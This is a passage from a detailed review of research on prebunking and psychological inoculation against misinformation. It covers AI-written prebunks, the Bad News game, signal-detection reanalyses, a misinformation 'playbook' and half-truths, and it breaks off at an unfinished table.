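The outcome measure is a better explanation. The inoculation teaches people to ask whether a farmer is an expert on genetics, and the headlines tested this directly, but the belief questions were about climate change and food safety themselves. A reader may well decide that a petition's signatories are unqualified and still become a little less sure that genetically modified food is safe. Van der Linden and colleagues asked only about the size of the consensus, which was both the subject of their message and the target of the attack, so people had to generalize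 much less from what they were taught to what they were asked.

The strength of the attack also varies between experiments. A weak attack makes any defence look useless, because researchers can detect protection only if the attack shifts beliefs in the unprotected group. In 2017, the petition erased a gain of 20 percentage points that people had made a few minutes earlier. It had very little effect on the more settled beliefs in the Dartmouth sample.

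For a campaign planner, all this favours a narrow prebunk that answers a specific claim to protect a specific belief. Protecting that belief may not change people's views on the wider issue. A town that wants to reassure people about recycled water could probably teach them to recognise a false claim about hormones in the supply without changing how they vote.

### Prebunks written by a language model

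A drawback of narrow prebunks is that every new claim needs a new text. These texts are hard to write because they must state the false claim clearly enough for people to recognise it later without making it convincing. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024; published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested whether a large language model could write them.

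The researchers began with the rumour that fraud is widespread in American elections. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, an article promoting the rumour, a set of facts from the federal cybersecurity agency's website, and instructions to write an inoculation. People with experience of writing prebunks kept reviewing the results and revising the instructions until the model produced an article that needed no editing. According to Mitchell Linegar, quoted in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, it took many attempts before the model weakened the claims and stopped repeating them word for word. The researchers then used the final instructions for four more rumours, about outdated voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines and the "blue shift", in which late-counted ballots favour Democrats.

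In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these prebunks or a neutral article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. Participants rated their confidence in the rumour from 0 to 10.

Among people who had read the neutral article, average confidence in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32. Among those who had read the prebunk, it went from 4.85 to 4.78. The difference between the groups was about half a point, a small effect by the usual convention (d = 0.23). The prebunk had an effect among Republicans, independents and Democrats. Democrats' confidence in the rumours also rose without the prebunk, from 2.60 to 3.30, compared with 2.67 to 2.82 with it.

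The rumours differed a great deal in how persuasive they were. The article on voter rolls raised confidence in the rumour by one point among readers who had not seen the prebunk, and the prebunk prevented almost all of that increase. The article on the blue shift persuaded nobody, so the prebunk had nothing to prevent.

When 82 per cent of the participants answered the questions again a week later, the effect on belief in the rumours was smaller but still present. The initial effect on trust in the election as a whole was modest. Confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately fell from 6.62 to 6.25 without a prebunk and from 6.69 to 6.52 with one, so the prebunk prevented about half of the decline. After a week this difference was no longer statistically significant. The 2024 version of the paper describes the result as increased confidence. The abstract of the published article,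 reproduced in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, says more accurately that the prebunks "modestly offset declines".

Linegar and colleagues report that articles written by the model alone worked as well as those written with human help. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because only the fraud article had gone through human review. They were therefore comparing one rumour with four others, and the rumours differed in how persuasive they were to start with. They also had not planned the comparison in advance.

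An article can change readers' minds without being accurate. The safeguards were the official facts in the model's instructions and human review of the first article. That may be enough for elections, where a public agency had already published answers to the common rumours. But the method relies on someone else maintaining a trustworthy set of facts, and the agency has since taken down the page the researchers used. On a newer technical subject there may be no such page, and an error in the model's text would reach every reader before anyone had checked it.

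The same team tried the method again with 5,432 voters in the last days of the 2024 campaign, in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). They assigned nine out of ten participants to a conversation with a chatbot and the rest to an article with matching content. Both formats reduced confidence in the rumours, immediately and again after the election. Articles did about as well as chatbots, but so few people read articles that the experiment could only have detected a large difference. Chatbots may have raised trust in the election overall slightly more than articles did. The prebunks also reduced belief in rumours they did not mention, which is further evidence that protection can carry over to related claims.

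Both experiments show that a model can write a prebunk that works. Neither included a group that read only the official facts, so they don't show whether presenting the facts as an inoculation works better than stating them plainly.

### Before or after the claim

Speed matters less if a later correction works equally well. Bolsen and Druckman found warnings more effective than corrections, but in most direct comparisons since then, corrections have worked better, usually by a small margin.

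In October 2022, researchers tested prebunks and debunks on 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each participant read an online news article making one of six false claims about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines, such as that the planet has not warmed since 1998. Some read a prebunk first, some read a debunk afterwards, and some read neither. Half of the prebunks and debunks were attributed to the European Commission, and the rest had no stated source.

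Prebunking and debunking both reduced agreement with the false claim, made the article seem less credible, and made people less willing to share it approvingly. With no source named, the debunk lowered the proportion of people who would share the article approvingly by 9.2 percentage points, and the prebunk lowered it by 5.8. Debunks were also slightly better at reducing agreement with the claim, but the two were equally good at reducing the article's perceived credibility.

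On average, naming the Commission neither helped nor hurt reliably, which should reassure public bodies that worry about putting their name on a prebunk. Among people with little trust in the European Union, however, a debunk from the Commission reduced the article's credibility less than an anonymous one did. This finding is tentative because the researchers asked about trust only at the end, when the messages could already have influenced it.

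The prebunks and debunks in the experiment differed in content as well as timing. Both explained misleading strategies in general, but only the debunks answered the claim itself. Since a close match to the claim seems to matter so much, this gave the debunks an advantage unrelated to timing. Participants also found the prebunks less relevant, and 32 per cent thought the prebunk was trying to manipulate them, compared with 26 per cent for the debunk. A warning about something people have not yet seen can easily seem unprompted, which may explain both results.

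Nadia Brashier, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of timing much better in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. They showed 2,683 people true and false headlines from social media. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" label just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, some saw it just after, and a control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone judged the same headlines without labels. Compared with the control group, participants made 5.7 per cent fewer errors if the label had come before the headline, 8.6 per cent fewer if it had come with the headline, and 25.3 per cent fewer if it had come afterwards.

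The likely reason is that people who have just read a headline have already begun to judge it, and the label then works as feedback on that judgement. This would fit the finding by Maertens and colleagues that memory makes protection last. But a one-word label is not an inoculation, because it contains no argument that readers could practise or apply elsewhere. The result is therefore better evidence about when to give people a verdict than about when to give them a refutation. Tay and colleagues used full refutations in an experiment on fair trade and found that both prebunking and debunking reduced people's reliance on misleading articles.

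All these experiments give debunking an advantage it rarely has in practice, because every participant who saw the false claim also saw the correction, usually within minutes. On the figures from the four European countries, a prebunk that reduces approving shares by 5.8 points among everyone who later sees the article does about as much good as a debunk that reduces them by 9.2 points among 63 per cent of those people. If the correction reaches fewer than that, the prebunk is the better choice. This assumes that the prebunk reaches everyone and keeps its full strength until the article appears, and neither is likely. Which method is better will often depend more on who can be reached, and when, than on how either method works psychologically.

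A campaign can also prebunk a predictable claim early, such as a rumour that returns at every election, and follow up with a correction. If nobody predicted the claim, the campaign can only correct it.

### Two averages that do not measure the same thing

Neither of the two pooled estimates that Nurse and Grant cite measures what is needed to compare acting early with debunking. The estimates are 0.36 for refuting scientific misconceptions in advance and 0.11 for debunking science misinformation. They seem to conflict with the direct comparisons because, taken at face value, they would make acting early three times as effective.

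*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the higher figure, 0.36, and pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct view. For example, one might tell students that the seasons are not caused by changes in the Earth's distance from the sun, a misconception many of them will have held for years. Danielson and colleagues describe refutation texts as traditionally a form of debunking, which becomes prebunking only for readers who do not yet hold the misconception. The 0.36 therefore does not measure protection before exposure.

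The average effect of 0.36 measures something different from most figures for debunking, because the comparison groups in these studies also read a text, usually one that explained the correct view without mentioning the mistake. It is therefore the benefit of adding a refutation to an explanation, and the benefit over reading nothing could be larger. The average is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.47, but results in individual settings vary much more. Danielson and colleagues expect the true effect in a new study to fall between −0.41 and 1.12, and none of the features they examined explained why some texts work better than others.

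The lower figure, 0.11, comes from a meta-analysis that Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published in 2023 and later corrected. It combines two measures. One is the correction effect, which is how far belief falls after a correction. The other is persistence, which is how much of the false belief remains compared with people who never met the misinformation. Chan and Albarracin gave persistence a negative sign and pooled it with the correction effect. In a simple case where every experiment supplies both measures, the result is

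debunking effect = (correction − persistence) / 2

Suppose people rate the claim that it is safer to drive without a seat belt at 30 out of 100. They rate it at 70 after watching the rescuer's video and at 45 after a correction. The correction effect is 25 and the persistence is 15, so the combined score is only 5, although the correction has reversed more than 60 per cent of the video's effect. If the correction had brought the rating down to 50, it would have reversed exactly half of the effect and the score would be zero.

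Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same criticism and attribute the near-zero result to pooling two different types of effect.

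Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined score as a measure of whether corrections defeat misinformation, which means more than reducing belief in it. Only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both measures, and pooling them let the researchers use all the data for their main question of when corrections work better or worse. They add that they never claimed corrections had no effect.

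Chan and Albarracin's other argument is less convincing. Studies with ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the published literature, and so do studies in which little misinformation persisted. The pooled results look balanced, which Chan and Albarracin take as a sign of validity, but results can also look balanced when they contain two opposite biases.

Taken alone, the correction effect is 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model. Both numbers are probably somewhat too high because of the missing studies. Even so, the figure for corrections is now about the same as that for refutation texts, so the apparent threefold advantage of acting early has disappeared.

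That similarity is not evidence that timing is irrelevant, either, because one figure compares corrected people with people who were left misinformed, and the other compares two kinds of teaching text. The closest figure to an average effect for protection in advance is still the 0.43 from the 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation, which measured resistance to persuasion, mostly on subjects other than science. Experiments that give the same refutation to some people before a claim and to others after it are a much better guide to whether timing matters, but there are only a few.

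## Does teaching manipulation techniques sharpen judgement or only spread suspicion?

A campaign can use technique-based inoculation when it cannot predict the next false claim. Someone who has learned how scare stories work should be harder to mislead about seat belts, vaccines or election fraud. But honest people tell frightening stories too, and a driver who learns to distrust every alarming post may dismiss a true one about the dangers of not wearing a seat belt.

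Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Some of them have gone back to the same experiments and come to opposite conclusions.

### The Bad News game

The best-known technique-based inoculation is Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe how it works in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The user plays a producer of fake news who has to gain followers while staying credible. Each choice, such as which made-up story to post, changes a follower meter and a credibility meter. A player whose credibility drops to zero loses.

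To win Bad News, the player has to use six techniques, earning a badge for each: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling (provoking people online to get a reaction). By the end of 2022, people had played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, works in nearly the same way with three techniques.

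Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed Bad News, published the first large evaluation in 2019. In a voluntary survey inside the game, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items, which the researchers had invented, fell by a d of at least 0.30. Ratings of the two true items hardly changed (a d of 0.04 or less).

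The apparent improvement in judgement may reflect the choice of true items, which were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players had heard both many times and rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before playing. A game could make people much more suspicious of news in general without making them doubt Brexit. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from rating the same items twice.

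Basol and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2020 by randomly assigning 198 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Their test had 18 false posts and three true ones, and the true ones were more obscure, such as a report that the Super Bowl's television ratings had hit a ten-year low. Trust in the false posts fell more among people who had played Bad News. The researchers presented this as clear evidence that the game worked, but they did not report the ratings of the true posts. Someone who called all 21 posts false would have been right 86 per cent of the time.

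Studies of inoculation still often leave out true content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies published between 2020 and 2024, with 85,373 participants. On average, inoculation made misleading content less credible to participants (d = 0.35) and made them less willing to share it (d = 0.23). These effects are respectable, but both outcomes concern only misleading content, so greater suspicion of everything could have produced them.

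### Separating discernment from suspicion

Signal detection theory is the usual tool for separating sharper judgement from greater suspicion. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch all the aircraft but raise many false alarms. Similarly, a reader who distrusts every news story will catch all the false ones but also reject the true ones.

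The theory assumes that every item gives a reader some impression of being false. False items give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two sets form overlapping bell curves. The reader flags an item as false when the impression passes a certain threshold. If H is the share of false items she flags and F is the share of true items she flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

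The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), represents discernment and is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The second, c, represents response bias and is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the reader flags items more readily.

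Suppose a woman takes a course on manipulation techniques. The table shows her judgements beforehand and two possible results.

| | False items flagged (H) | True items flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After, if she is more discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

If a reader has only become more suspicious, she has lowered her threshold for calling items false, so she catches more false items but also rejects more true ones, and her d′ stays at 1.37. If she has become more discerning, she catches the same extra false items without rejecting any more true ones, and her d′ rises to 1.68.

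Her c also falls in the second case, because she flags more items overall. A shift in response bias therefore does not prove that people have become unfair to true content. Researchers have to look at F to find that out.

How harmful the extra suspicion is depends on how much of what people normally read is false. Suppose it makes a reader reject an additional one in ten of both the false posts and the true ones. If 50 of the next 1,000 posts she sees are false, she will catch 5 more false posts but wrongly reject 95 more true ones. The same change would look much better in an experiment where most of the items are false.

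The definitions vary between papers. For example, Pfänder and Altay define a "hit" in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* as a true item that someone rates as accurate. This gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of c.

When participants rate items on a scale, researchers can calculate H and F for every cut-off and plot them as a curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher reliability rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one.

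### Conflicting reanalyses

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to five earlier papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. In the survey with the items about Trump and Brexit, the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, a small but statistically reliable gain. In the data from Basol and colleagues, it rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who had played Bad News, but this rise was not statistically significant. These players lowered their ratings of both true and false posts.

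They then pooled eight before-and-after comparisons of people who had played one of the games and five of people who had played Tetris or no game. The figures are effect sizes (d).

| | Bad News or Go Viral! | Tetris or no game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to call items false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

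The second row is good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but the first row is weaker evidence that they did not improve discernment. Judging by the published test statistics, the true difference in discernment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.38, a range that includes a gain as large as the 0.30 that Maertens and colleagues found for a short video. Several of the experiments also had only two or three true items, which makes it hard to measure how well people recognise them.

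*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent experiment made up of four parallel replications by teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each team tested participants with 24 false and eight true posts before and after they played Bad News or Tetris. Nearly all of the 353 participants were also students. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false posts fell (d = 0.58), but so did belief in true ones (d = 0.51). Discernment, measured by the area under the curve, did not improve. The researchers calculated that the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one. One of the four teams found a larger drop for false posts than for true ones, but the result only just reached significance.

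Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. They pooled the published studies and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell real information from misinformation.

The developers of the games and videos then replied with their own analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford, who had found the earlier criticism serious, writes that the new results moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

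By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found that inoculation did not improve discernment but made people more likely to call information false. Training in media literacy had a similar effect. Only paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them more suspicious. The paper is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, which means it compares several treatments at once through their shared comparison groups. It uses individual participants' answers instead of published averages.

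### How the same method can give opposite answers

The two largest analyses each include over 30,000 people, but most participants in the network meta-analysis never received an inoculation. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, the main analysis included 19,260 people, of whom only 729 had inoculation. The extended analysis of all 30,530 people included 2,711 who had inoculation, plus 1,466 who had it together with feedback.

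The estimates from the main analysis are correspondingly imprecise. Inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with an interval from −0.127 to 0.144, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit. At the upper end of that interval, the woman on the course would catch about 75 per cent of false items instead of 70, without misjudging more true ones. Inoculation also shifted responses towards suspicion by 0.104, with an interval that only just excluded zero. A shift of that size would make her flag about three more items in every hundred, whether true or false.

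The researchers also had to turn ratings into yes-or-no judgements. On scales with a middle point, such as the seven-point scale in the Bad News studies, they treated middle answers as missing and excluded participants with missing answers. This excluded 27.68 per cent of participants across the whole analysis. People who often answer "unsure" may well respond differently to training. The researchers ran a check using only scales without a middle point, but none of the participants in it had been inoculated.

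The choice of test items explains more of the disagreement. People's trust in a true item as familiar as Brexit can hardly fall, so added suspicion affects only their ratings of false items, and the standard measures record better discernment. An experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues with two sets of items fits this explanation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the Bad News game made players more suspicious of the set in which true and false posts were hard to tell apart, but changed neither suspicion nor discernment with the easier set.

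Very obscure true items have the opposite problem, because knowing six manipulation techniques won't help anyone work out whether the Super Bowl's ratings hit a ten-year low. A fair test needs true items that people are unsure about but could reasonably judge.

The false posts in many of these experiments can also match the lesson too closely, because the researchers wrote them to display the techniques the game teaches. Players who recognise those techniques will do well on the test even if misinformation on social media looks different. The researchers have partly answered this objection. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that people who played Bad News became more resistant to misinformation that had gone viral on social media.

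Simchon and colleagues also pooled videos with games. In the developers' video experiments, people usually have to distinguish manipulative posts from neutral ones, whereas the reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined how well people tell true news from false. If a treatment improves the first skill more than the second, it will look more effective in an analysis that includes many video experiments.

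Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more such experiments won't remove it. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and he praises the group for registering its plans in advance and publishing its data and code. Authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because the critical reanalysis also relied entirely on experiments by the games' developers and their colleagues.

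Independent data should therefore count for a lot, but there is little of it. Stafford cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as an independent demonstration that inoculation increases suspicion, but a later paper on a misinformation "playbook" lists it as a test of fact-checks and media-literacy tips. The student replications are a better example of independent data, although they were small and tested only one game on one kind of participant.

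Inoculation probably helps people judge the sort of material its developers use in their tests. The evidence that it helps them judge ordinary news is much weaker, and the independent evidence on Bad News suggests that the game makes people more suspicious of news rather than better at judging it.

The developers have also tried to improve the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found that discernment improved when players also did exercises with feedback. This fits the theory, because a player who learns that she has just rejected a true story has a reason to raise her threshold again. Bad News rewards players for using the techniques but doesn't give them this kind of practice.

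Recent reviews have not settled this question. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such games improve discernment or risk making people sceptical of all news. *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026), a systematic review by Loughnan and colleagues, describes the games and videos as new applications of several recent extensions of inoculation theory, so the older average of 0.43 for resistance to persuasion can't substitute for evidence about them.

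### Recognising manipulation and recognising falsehood

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested the difference between these two skills directly in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024). They ran five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on true and false stories about current events. Some of the headlines used highly emotional language. Participants in the inoculation groups first watched a video about emotional manipulation.

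According to Khimani's summary in *Does misinformation inoculation really work?*, the video helped people recognise emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They improved at the second task only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt. The researchers suspect that people on social media often overlook accuracy. Someone may notice that a headline is written to make them angry without considering whether it is true.

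There is also a statistical reason. A technique is a sign of falsehood only if it is more common in false content than in true content:

odds of being false after noticing the technique = odds before × (share of false items that use it / share of true items that use it)

Suppose a post is equally likely to be true or false, and 65 per cent of false posts make an emotional appeal. If 10 per cent of true posts also make one, noticing the appeal raises the chance that the post is false from 50 to 87 per cent. If half of true posts make one, the chance rises only to 57 per cent. A road-safety advertisement about a child who died without a seat belt, for example, makes an emotional appeal and may be accurate.

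In many experiments, researchers put manipulation techniques in all the misleading posts and keep them out of the others, so spotting a technique is enough to identify a misleading post. A lesson that works well in these experiments could be nearly useless on a news site where true and false stories use similar language.

People can get better at spotting manipulation without becoming more discerning, even when spotting it is their only task. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested six videos of about 90 seconds each in two experiments, with 1,583 and 1,603 participants. The first three dealt with polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The polarisation video told of a pineapple-pizza lover caught in disgraceful acts, and explained how people use rare cases like this to turn an audience against a whole group. The other three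 covered logical fallacies: whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing someone else), moving the goalposts (demanding a different kind of evidence once someone has met the original demand) and the straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's argument).

A comparison group watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated how manipulative a set of social media posts were. Each manipulative post had a neutral counterpart on the same topic, and each participant saw only one of the two. The table shows the first experiment's results as effect sizes (d) relative to the comparison group.

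| Video | Rating of posts using that technique as manipulative | Telling them from neutral posts |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02 (not significant) |

Each of the six videos made people better at detecting the technique it described, but only the ones on polarisation and the straw man significantly improved discernment. The video on moving the goalposts appeared to make people distrust both kinds of post.

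People who watched the fake-experts video also rated neutral posts from the polarisation and conspiracy sets as more manipulative (d = 0.28 and 0.22), though the video had no significant effect on ratings of neutral posts about experts. The polarisation video helped people distinguish fake-expert posts from neutral ones more than the fake-experts video did, so viewers may not learn quite what a video's makers meant to teach.

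The results for the first three videos depend somewhat on the method of analysis. In an exploratory analysis that accounted for differences between individual posts, each of the three significantly improved discernment for its own technique, though the gains were small. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that four of the six videos failed. But if the only measure had been how many manipulative posts people spotted, all six would have looked successful, including the one on moving the goalposts.

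The manipulative posts were not always false, either. One claimed that left-wing and right-wing people differ in intelligence, for which Biddlestone and colleagues say there is some preliminary evidence. They counted it as manipulative because it raised the subject to set groups against each other. A participant could correctly identify the manipulation but wrongly conclude that the claim was false.

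### The misinformation playbook

One response is to teach techniques and also tell people that a technique proves nothing on its own. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They first studied which persuasion strategies misinformation uses, instead of choosing a handful themselves. They used 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 fact-checking organisations had examined between January 2019 and April 2024.

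A language model first labelled the tactics in every claim. Two researchers then reduced about 28,000 labels to 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims, and appeals to fear in 30 per cent. Manipulating information was far more common than inventing it. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear in all 15 languages that had enough claims to check.

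This is a much broader basis than the six techniques in Bad News. But fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, and they rated more than three-quarters of these false or misleading. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary true news uses the same strategies. Judging how informative a technique is requires comparing that rate with the rate in false or misleading news.

Guo and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group got no briefing, one got an accuracy prompt, and one got only a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false. The other two read about the 13 strategy groups, including how common each is and which tend to go together, and practised identifying them on three claims with feedback. One of these two also got the reminder, completing the full briefing.

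Each participant used a 1-to-7 scale to rate the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and a language model wrote the false ones about the same events.

On average, the full briefing did not significantly improve discernment. The gap between the average ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the briefing than without it (d = 0.15, p = .39). A secondary measure, the area under the curve, is the chance of rating a true claim above a false one. It was 80 per cent with the briefing and 76 per cent without, a difference that just reached significance.

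The effect depended on how familiar people were with the topic. On unfamiliar claims, the briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar claims, it made almost no difference (0.04 points). Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance. They explain the result by arguing that people judge a claim by the facts they know, and rely on how it is presented when they don't know any. The accuracy prompt did not help on unfamiliar claims, perhaps because a reminder to think about accuracy does little for someone with no relevant knowledge.

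The finding is promising for new subjects, where most people know little and fact-checkers have not yet caught up, but it is fragile. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. About 15 per cent of people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8 per cent in the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Because a language model wrote all the false claims, the results may not apply to misinformation that people write.

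The evidence that the briefings spread little if any suspicion is firmer. Belief in true claims averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the statistical test ruled out all but small differences from the group with no briefing. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points with the full briefing. The more discerning woman in the earlier example showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Avoiding extra suspicion matters because, according to a review that Guo and colleagues cite, people already doubt true news more than they believe false news.

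It is less clear that the reminder protected belief in true claims, since people who learned the strategies without it did not lose that belief either. Stronger evidence for including the reminder comes from a separate test, in which the researchers asked language models to rate the claims as simulated American adults. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, was taught only the strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder added, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, got better at telling true claims from false ones with or without the reminder, but improved more with it.

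Simulated readers provide only weak evidence of how real readers would respond. Still, the reminder takes only a sentence, and no group that received it became more cynical. A lesson about frightening stories on seat belts could include a reminder that some frightening stories are true, and that the next step is to find out how often such accidents happen.

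## Does it work against half-truths?

Half-truths are a problem for any method that trains people to tell true from false, because much of what a half-truth states may be true. After an accuracy prompt, for example, people may correctly decide that a misleading post is true. Studies that use accuracy ratings have the same problem, because someone who rates a half-truth as accurate is mistaken only if she also believes what it suggests.

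Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the conclusion it encourages differs from the conclusion the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. By this definition, a test of inoculation against half-truths has to measure what people conclude. Like any test of discernment, it also has to include similar-looking messages that are not misleading.

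### Ways to mislead with true statements

The simplest way to mislead people with true statements is to select the evidence. Yi describes a social media post that gave correct figures for how one measure of poverty had changed in the United States under Donald Trump and under Joe Biden. It encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it. The post paid little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes or the choice of measure. Because the figures are correct, a critic has to explain what else affected poverty in those years, which takes much longer than reading the post.

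Other half-truths leave out the context needed to interpret a fact. In early 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, more than 50 million Facebook users saw a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and whose death the authorities were investigating. The headline was true. But when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will die within two weeks for unrelated reasons, so readers needed to know whether such deaths had become more common. An honest reply could not have ruled out the vaccine in this case either, because nobody yet knew the cause of death.

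A half-truth can also combine a true premise with a conclusion that does not follow from it. In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti and colleagues (2022) wrote an experimental post which stated that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, and that sustainability is therefore about choosing the environment over people. The first claim is true, so a critic has to accept it, reject the second, and explain why the second does not follow.

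Insinuation leaves the conclusion to the reader. In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues describe an article they wrote for an experiment on fair trade. They asked in it why large organisations compete to be the middlemen and who benefits most, then mentioned an executive at one such organisation who had bought a few houses since starting the job. They never claimed that middlemen take the money. A critic has to state that claim to answer it, and the writer can then deny having made it.

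Misleading environmental advertising, or greenwashing, often uses vague terms and flattering comparisons. Timmons, Whelan and Kelly (2023), in *An experimental test of a greenwashing inoculation intervention*, give the example of a company that calls its new phone "green technology". The phrase has no fixed meaning, so no evidence could prove it false. Another company advertises an SUV as fuel-efficient compared with other SUVs. That may be true, but a smaller car would use less fuel. A critic has to argue for a different comparison, and which comparison is fair depends partly on what the buyer would otherwise have bought.

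These types overlap. The headline about the doctor also insinuated that the vaccine was to blame. A half-truth also doesn't have to be deliberate. Tay and colleagues mention the American Diabetes Association, which answered a question on its website about whether too much sugar causes diabetes by explaining other causes, such as genetics. The explanations were correct but could lead people to underestimate the role of a high-sugar diet.

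Half-truths may also be hard to counter for psychological reasons. People who work out a conclusion for themselves may connect it with more of what they already know, and so remember it better. A correction also works best when people notice that it contradicts something they believed, which is harder when the original only implied it. Tay and colleagues therefore predicted that insinuation would be harder to counter than open falsehood. They also predicted that a prebunk would work better against it than a debunk, because a prebunk arrives before people have drawn any conclusion.

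Lessons in technique face a further difficulty, because even careful reading may not reveal what a half-truth leaves out. Yi gave five language models more than 2,000 messages, nearly all of them misleading, with a short description of the context but without the fact-checks. Between 84 and 97 per cent of the models' descriptions of what readers would conclude fully matched the reference. The models were much worse at identifying how each message misled, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone scrolling past a post also lacks the fact-checks, though people may perform differently from the models.

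### How common half-truths are

One estimate comes from Yi's collection of 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025, all examined by fact-checkers, mostly at American organisations. A language model proposed labels for how each message misled, and people checked them. The table covers the 2,052 messages that received a label.

| Main way of misleading | Share of messages |
|---|---|
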